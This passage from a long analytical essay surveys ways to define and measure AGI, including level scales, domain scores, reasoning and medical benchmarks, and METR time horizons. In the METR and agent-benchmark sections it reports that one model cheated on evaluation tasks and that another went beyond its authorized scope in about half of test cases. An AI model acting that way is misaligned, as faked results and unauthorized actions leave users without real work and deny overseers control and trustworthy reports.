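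The choice of tasks can halve a system's score. Psychologists use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to sort human mental abilities into broad groups, such as reasoning and memory, under a single general factor. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on CHC for a measure of generality that gives half the total to sensing and moving. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the same theory but leave out physical abilities, so the same system could get 100%. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 and built their ten domains from the rest.

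Morris and colleagues, who also leave out physical tasks, would rather test systems on open-ended work that people value than on tasks that are merely easy to grade. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. They are wary of borrowing tests from psychology, because a test that measures memory or reasoning in people may measure something else in a machine.

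A tester also has to choose which people to compare a system with and whether they may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open. For self-driving cars, they think the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is how people would otherwise drive. By the same reasoning, a system's level on the DeepMind scale can change as people's tools improve. If the comparison group becomes skilled accountants with AI assistants, a system at the 60th percentile could drop below the 50th, and so from Level 2 to Level 1 in accounting, without getting any worse.

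### Best work or usual work

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 80% of the time and gets five independent tries. It will succeed at least once in 99.97% of cases, but all five times in only 33%. A company that reports the first figure will seem to have a far better product than one that reports the second, even if their systems are the same.

Which figure matters depends on how easily someone can recognize a failure. If a computer can check a proof, one success is enough, and a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time. But when a system keeps a company's accounts, an error may go unnoticed for months. Morris and colleagues lean toward dependability. They rejected the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs, partly because a model that can do math without being "reliably correct" does not perform well enough. But they set no success rate, and one can't be inferred from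 a percentile. A system could outperform 90% of accountants on average and still make disastrous errors more often than any of them.

On OpenAI's scale, the way to treat uneven results should probably depend on the level. A user who hands over several days of work needs an agent that usually succeeds, so Level 3 calls for a measure of reliability. A good invention is valuable however many failures came before it, so a low success rate matters less at Level 4, provided someone can tell good ideas from bad ones.

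### One profile, three levels

Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults in ten domains, and it scores at the 99th, 99th, 96th, 93rd, 91st, 90th, 70th, 55th, 40th and 20th percentiles. DeepMind's thresholds are the 50th percentile for Level 2, the 90th for Level 3 and the 99th for Level 4. The system's level depends on how many domains must reach a given threshold.

| Rule | Domains required | Level | Reason |
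|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 of 10 | 3 | Six domains are at the 90th percentile or above |
| Four fifths | 8 of 10 | 2 | Eight are at the 50th or above, but only six at the 90th |
| Nine tenths | 9 of 10 | 1 | Only eight reach the 50th |
| Every domain | 10 of 10 | 1 | Two are below the 50th |

"Levels of AGI" supports more than one of these rules. Morris and colleagues define a level by the minimum performance over "most" tasks, and they write that a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark. Taken literally, that gives Level 3. But a few lines later they decline to fix a share. They mention 90% only as an example and expect "a very high percentage" that is probably not 100%, a standard that six domains out of ten would not meet. They also write that, to show that a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that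 people can typically do and the system cannot, which is close to requiring every domain.

On the best reading, a simple majority is too lenient and requiring every domain is probably too strict. The other two rules put the system at Level 2 or Level 1, and Morris and colleagues don't say which is right. They also leave open whether some tasks are compulsory, although they call learning new skills essential to generality. If the 20th-percentile score in the example is for learning new skills, making that test compulsory would keep the system at Level 1 under any of the four rules. Few people would think the same score for judging music should keep it there.

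A small change near a threshold can also change the overall level. If the system slips from the 90th to the 89th percentile in one domain, only five domains reach the Level 3 threshold, and the simple majority gives Level 2. The way testers divide the work into domains can have the same effect. If they merge the six strongest domains into three and leave the others alone, three domains of seven reach the 90th percentile. The simple majority then gives Level 2 and four fifths gives Level 1, although the system itself has not changed. A rule therefore means little unless testers fix the list of domains before they see the results.

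### An average over ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues did fix such a list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and they adapt psychologists' tests of people. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, which they divide among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. Anyone can assess a system by hand against the listed tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as remembering a short list of digits or the gist of a film.

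| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking result is that both scores for storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, are zero. GPT-5 got no marks for it despite full marks in mathematics. The equal weights favor breadth, so lasting memory counts exactly as much as speed on simple tasks. A user who wants a colleague who learns the job would weight the two very differently.

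The totals are not percentiles, so GPT-5's 57% does not place it at DeepMind Level 2. They also compare systems with a well-educated adult, whereas the DeepMind scale uses skilled adults. A history graduate may be well educated and know no accounting, so a system could match her and still fall far short of the median accountant. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures cognitive ability rather than specialized, economically valuable know-how, and does not directly predict automation.

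The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used their published table. The 57% is a fair score for one system from 2025, but its maker has since replaced that model, so the score does not describe the state of AI in December 2026.

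### Levels with numeric gates

Chojecki's scale sets a separate minimum for each ability. A system gets the highest level at which it meets every minimum, so a high score on one ability can't make up for a low score on another. The levels run from AAI-0, fixed office automation, to AAI-4, "Full AGI", with superintelligence above it as AAI-5. Systems are scored from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and output for the money. AAI-4 requires at least 0.90 on autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 on memory and accuracy about the world, 0.80 on tool use and output for the money, 0.70 on coordination, and 0.60 on self-revision. Physical action is optional.

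The system must also improve itself. At AAI-2, its overall score must rise through its own efforts for at least seven consecutive days in one domain. It must also keep at least 80% of its baseline score for seven days while testers change the interfaces and software around it, without human repairs. At AAI-3, it must find and install a new kind of tool and perform better because of it. To confirm the cause, testers remove the tool and check that the gain disappears. This is a much better test than asking whether a system "learns", because it specifies what counts as failure.

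Chojecki's index is a weighted geometric mean of the scores on each axis. With ten equally weighted scores, it is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the index zero. An optional penalty for uneven profiles multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. If we treat the invented system's percentiles as scores out of 100, their ordinary average is 75 and their geometric mean is 68, which the penalty lowers to 32.

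Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 have a self-revision score of zero by definition, so their index is zero whether they are scripted office programs or capable agents. A system that outperformed every professional but did not improve itself would also remain below AAI-2, which is a strange place for it on a scale of progress toward AGI.

Chojecki's proposal is theoretical. It does not score any real system, leaves the tests to later papers, and gives no figure for the rate of self-improvement that AAI-3 and AAI-4 require. To use the gates, a developer would first have to build the tasks and choose the scores that count as 0 and 1 on each axis. Those decisions could change a system's level as easily as the choice between a majority and four fifths.

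### Definitions that could settle a dispute

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), Aguilera Briones rates prominent definitions of AGI on whether independent evaluators could use them to decide if a system qualifies. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria, and Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine the marks into a total.

| Criterion | DeepMind scale | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
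|---|---|---|---|
| A test with a reproducible result | Partial | Partial | High |
| Breadth as a requirement | High | Partial | High |
| A clear position on autonomy | High | Partial | Partial |
| A precise standard of comparison | Partial | Partial | High |
| A stable meaning over time | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Aguilera Briones gives the DeepMind scale high marks for rating generality on its own axis and for explicitly treating autonomy as separate, but only a partial mark for testing because it has no benchmark. OpenAI's charter uses human workers as the standard but doesn't specify which occupations, what quality of work or what cost. Aguilera Briones did not mark OpenAI's five-level list. It would probably do worse than the charter on breadth, since it lets a company choose the one field in which its system reasons or invents best.

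Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. The high mark *A Definition of AGI* received for testing means only that people can repeat the procedure. It is still unclear whether a memory test for people measures the same ability in a machine, a problem Morris and colleagues had warned about.

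Aguilera Briones considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition that counts success on a chosen set of tasks can confirm this claim. *A Definition of AGI* also compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires a match across all ten domains, and the 2025 scores fall short of that. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and on the standard of comparison, yet disagree about whether a system is AGI because they combine the results differently.

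### Should a weak domain cap the level?

Mollick includes the unevenness in his label, "Jagged AGI". In April 2025, he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly qualify for it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that an expert often had to find out where they could be trusted. In "Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI" (November 2026), he applies the label to Fable 5.2, though he thinks the weaknesses are now harder to describe.

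Mollick gave the model hard tasks in unrelated fields. It turned a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console on the first try, apparently without public instructions, by reading the code of the two apps that control the device. He also asked it to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. For the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the model ran the business, some of the infrastructure it relied on did not exist yet, and the model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

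In the third task, Fable had a different weakness: it didn't notice problems in its own work. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list and used other agents to criticize the text and check the facts, and Mollick found no major errors. However, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the effect of a poem's rhythm without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

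These demonstrations are good, but they are weak as measurements because one person chose the tasks, judged most of the results, and did not repeat the tasks to see how often the model would do as well. They show something close to the model's best work, and the Auden result came from Fable and Mollick working together. Still, they make it hard to argue that the model is strong only in programming.

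In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a weak domain should hold down the whole score. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. In Fourati's account, human abilities depend on one another, so limits on working memory restrict reasoning, and a severe deficit in one faculty tends to impair the rest. Engineers find the same in complex systems, where the weakest part often limits the whole.

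Fourati therefore recalculates the scores from *A Definition of AGI* with a family of averages. Each raises the domain scores to a power *p*, averages them and takes the *p*th root of the result. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give low scores more weight. The result is the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score matters. Averaging the results over *p* from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

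The size of the fall is partly an artifact of how zeros are handled. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A constant a hundred times smaller would give about 10%. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where versions of it scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, so this is weak support for the lower figure. The choice of average matters much less for a profile without zeros. The invented system gets 75 from the ordinary average, 68 from the geometric mean and 59 from the harmonic mean, and falls to 20 only under the strictest rule, which takes the lowest score.

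The objection also applies less to the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues than to the scores they give systems that fall short of it. They reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. Lower scores can mislead, because a system could reach 90% while being unable to retain anything new.

A cap makes sense when the work needs the missing ability and nothing else supplies it. Psychologists find that abilities are linked in people, but this may not hold for machines, whose uneven profiles are the reason for the dispute. A harness that stores notes can make up for some of a model's missing memory, but taste and the ability to notice one's own mistakes are harder to add with software. Mollick suspects he could make a real attempt at the newsletter business if a person put in a few hours a week. With that help, the weak spots would matter little. With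 the original twenty minutes of human attention a month, they could make the business fail, however good the plan was.

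## Judging Level 2: reasoning

OpenAI's fuller description of Level 2 is basic problem-solving on a par with a person with a doctorate but no tools. A tester could turn this into an exam with problems from several unrelated subjects that take several steps to solve, have a checkable answer and do not appear in the training data. A system would be a reasoner if, in most subjects, it did at least as well as people with doctorates in that subject who took the same exam. Nobody seems to have run exactly this exam, but existing tests cover much of it, and judging by their results, systems are well past an early stage of OpenAI Level 2. The systems' clearest remaining weakness is in reading images.

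### How a reasoning model works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. A reasoning model first writes a chain of intermediate steps, where it can break up the problem, try an approach, check the result and start again. Each token in the chain adds another round of computation, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Harder problems tend to get longer chains, and many products also let the user set how much reasoning the model does.

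Developers train this behavior with reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI did not publish the details for o1, its first reasoning model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses each answer's "advantage":

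advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers, including their intermediate steps, and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate good reasoning. DeepSeek's first version learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own work, and its score on the AIME, a competition for strong US high school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

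If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a reliable way to grade the answers. The need for reliable grading is probably one reason reasoning models improved first in mathematics and programming, where a program can often grade the answers.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs*, published by OpenAI in September 2024, reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single try per problem, while GPT-4o, which did not reason at length first, got 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, o1 scored about 78%, against about 70% for people with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better at some problems that someone with a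 doctorate should be able to solve, but not more capable than such a person in every respect. That description is close to the wording of OpenAI Level 2, and it supports Altman's statement in autumn 2024 that the company had reached that level. "Early" also fit, because the evidence came from a few kinds of exam question.

### Problems that take experts days

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, is much harder than the AIME. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes its first three tiers as research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The fourth tier is harder. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, so models can't find the answers online. The problems have known solutions, as the website systems-analysis.ru explains, and Epoch collects unsolved ones separately.

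In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and the AGI Society included that figure in its review. Solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version would give that score.

Forecasters had not expected Astra to score this high. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* is a prediction market on the top score by the end of 2026. At one point, its traders thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely, with a 30% chance. They put the chance of 90% or more at only 4%, but Astra passed 90% almost four months before the deadline.

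Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Epoch's audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Scores rose after Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. But even if GPT-5 Pro had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems on top of its six, it would have solved only 18 of 41, or 44%, so most of the gain must have come from better models.

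OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has had access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro. Over two runs it solved eight different problems, and five of them were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Its 2,500 questions span dozens of fields (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organizers rejected any question a leading model could already answer. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 scored 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, scored around 50%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools.

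Hardly anyone with a doctorate could come near a score of 57% on the exam. A chemist might answer some of the chemistry questions and almost nothing on classical languages. OpenAI's Level 2 requires the ability of one such person, so a system can meet it while missing two questions in five. The exam also depends heavily on obscure knowledge. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports, and an excellent reasoner who has never studied bird anatomy would have to guess.

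### Against physicians

A test of OpenAI Level 2 should give people and AI the same problems under the same rules, which neither benchmark does. Microsoft did this in a study of medical diagnosis, which *Science* published on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), explains the method.

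The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model with the whole case file gives only the information requested. If the file lacks a requested test result, the model makes up one that is consistent with the case, since "not available" would hint that the test wasn't useful. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or above counts as correct because it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

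Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor, for example, keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right by itself and 79.9% in a version of this harness that cut the average cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397. The underlying model therefore supplied most of the diagnostic skill, and the harness mainly reduced the cost. A more expensive version reached 85.5%.

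The published study has these results, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the journal | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical, from emergency departments | 80% | 47% |

Under OpenAI's wording, the person has no tools, so the 22% is arguably the right comparison for the hard cases. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally refer such cases to specialists or discuss them in a team. The hard cases are therefore unfair to them under the rule that people should be tested in their own subject. The emergency cases better match both the physicians and the word "basic", and the system still led on them by 33 percentage points.

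A model might also have read the journal's cases during training. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this, because many were published after the models' training data ended. A larger limitation is that the simulations can't show whether patients would do better. That matters a great deal for using the system, but less for judging whether it can diagnose patients. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

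Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used actual emergency department cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1. OpenAI's 2024 claim to Level 2 looks better in hindsight, since the model behind it could do more than pass exams.

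### Questions that people find easy

Models that solve research-level mathematics still make mistakes that look absurd. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often this happens with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the original questions and kept only those that tripped up at least one of five models in four tries and that at least three of four people solved. The people had pen and paper but no calculator or internet, and typically needed about a minute. The researchers then added three close variants of each question, making 136 families of four.

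Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would be right on a single try and the chance that it would be right on all 16 tries across a family, with four tries at each of four questions.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
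| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These are the five best of 18 models, and they average 86% on the stricter measure. The two columns roughly show a model's usual performance and its floor. Peak performance is higher than either, since all five models got at least one answer right in every family. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. But errors rarely show that a model lacks a skill altogether. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made errors, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

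On the 136 original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less than any of the five models scored on one try over the full set. All four people were right on only 86 of the questions, or 63%. This comparison favors people, because the researchers dropped questions that people found hard and chose ones that models had failed. Nobody asked the same person 16 times. The 86% therefore falls short of perfection, which is a sensible standard for software that runs unattended, but it does not show that models are less dependable than a person.

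The kinds of mistakes matter more for OpenAI Level 2. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. On the original candidate questions, people found counting objects among the easiest tasks and did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

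Longer reasoning does little for this weakness. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its score on the 16-try measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. More steps can catch an arithmetic error, but if the model has misread the picture, they will usually start from the same wrong information.

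Some of the failures are in reasoning. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail in the question and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. People with doctorates make this mistake too, but a model that makes it on an easy riddle could also make it with an unusual patient who resembles a textbook case. Even GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 88.9% on the 16-try measure for reasoning and language, although that group has only 18 families, so failing two is enough to produce that score.

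*Humanity's First Exam* therefore bears on OpenAI Level 2 but doesn't overturn the placement. The level compares a system's problem-solving with a person's, and people also make careless mistakes. The results would count against the placement under a stricter reading, in which a system has to solve everything people solve easily, including problems posed in pictures. An engineer who can't read a drawing reliably has a serious handicap, even with excellent mathematics. The gap in vision is closing quickly, at least at OpenAI. On the vision questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the 16-try measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

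### Whether "early" still fits

All these tests have answer keys, but people with doctorates also work on questions where experts disagree about what a good answer would look like, such as why an empire fell. It is harder to show that a system matches a historian on those questions, so the evidence for OpenAI Level 2 is strongest in mathematics, science and medicine, where examiners can agree on the answer. But OpenAI's description requires only *basic* problem-solving. If a system solves problems that take mathematicians days, it would be odd to exclude it because no one has graded its work in history.

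Systems reached Level 2 on OpenAI's scale two years ago and have since far exceeded it in several fields, so "early L2" is the wrong description of their reasoning in December 2026. They might still not have reached Level 3, but a test that ends after one answer or one diagnosis can't show whether a system could work for a user over several days.

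## Judging Level 3: acting for a user

The fuller description of OpenAI's Level 3, systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, is a better basis for a test than "systems that can take actions". A tester would need to know how long a job the agent can finish, how often it succeeds, how many kinds of work it can do and how much supervision it needs. Job length is best measured by the time a skilled person would take, because agents usually work several times faster than people. By that measure, "several days" means about 24 working hours or more.

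By that standard, agents had probably reached Level 3 in self-contained software work by autumn 2026, if finishing about half of such jobs is enough. There is less evidence for other work, and it is much less favorable. Published tests don't yet show agents reliably finishing jobs of that length in any field.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures task length and success rate together, using a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the work takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate.

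METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. METR then gives the agent six separate runs at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from length:

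chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

These are the most recent models in METR's data file as of October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

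| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
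| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

For Claude Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. If the curve also held at higher success rates, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of up to about 27 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

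METR measures the 17-hour horizon on tasks that come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge. It compares them with work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 17 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

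A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks it always completes can hand those over with some confidence, even though the average success rate looks poor.

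### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, since only five of its 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

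Outside analysis suggests that these problems affect any single model's horizon more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get little harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

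In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-6 Astra, than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness (METR, 2026). The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Level 3 measures what a system can do, regardless of whether anyone wants the actions it takes. The lowest figure is the most sensible for judging Level 3, because a user whose agent fakes a result still doesn't have the work.

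On November 20, METR published measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year and put the chance of more than 40 hours at one in five.

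The work week is presumably a 50% horizon, as on METR's main chart. For the models in the table, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter. If that also holds for Astra, the longest jobs it can finish four times out of five would take a person between four and ten hours.

### Twenty-four steps in a row

An agent must be very reliable at each step to finish long jobs. Suppose a three-day job consists of 24 one-hour steps, and the agent gets each step right 97% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and any failure ruins the job, the agent finishes 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of its jobs. With 99% per step, it finishes 79%. To finish 90%, it needs about 99.6% per step, which is one failure in roughly 230 hours of work.

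Real agents don't fit this model well, because they repair many of their own mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If it fixes 85% of its errors, a step that goes right 97% of the time at first ends up right 99.55% of the time, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 48% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

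Failures also cluster. An agent might misunderstand 3% of its jobs from the start, get every step of those wrong, and make no mistakes in the others. Its success rate per step would still be 97%, but it would finish 97% of its jobs.

METR's figures suggest that one or both of these effects occur. If an agent had the same risk of failure in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so its 50% horizon would be just under ten hours. METR's estimate is 17.4 hours, which means the agent does better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict from its record on shorter ones.

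An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it. Error messages and automatic tests can reveal mistakes in software, but a market report that uses last year's prices triggers no error. Multiplying the success rates of the steps may therefore give a better estimate of success on the whole task for much office work than for software.

### What agent benchmarks count as success

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer as a person does, through its ordinary programs. The original OSWorld graded the state of the computer after the agent finished, such as whether a file had the right contents. OpenAI reported that in simulations on the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Even for Astra, more than one task in four went wrong, and the tasks were far shorter than several days.

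Terminal-Bench gives agents technical jobs on a command line, and automatic tests check the result. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led version 2.1 with 88.8%, according to Enterprise DNA. Newer models have probably passed that score.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies a stricter standard by judging whether the person who maintains a software project would accept the agent's change. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The two coding benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the difference in scores. The standard still matters for Level 3 because a change that passes every test can leave a person with hours of work if it is badly organized or doesn't suit the rest of the project.

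An agent also needs more supervision if it does things nobody authorized. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model went beyond its authorized scope in 0% of test cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of zero on a developer's own test can't rule out rare cases, but the older model's rate was high enough that someone would have had to watch it closely.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

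ARC-AGI-3, from the organization ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. The benchmark also measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent uses with the median for people who completed the same level.

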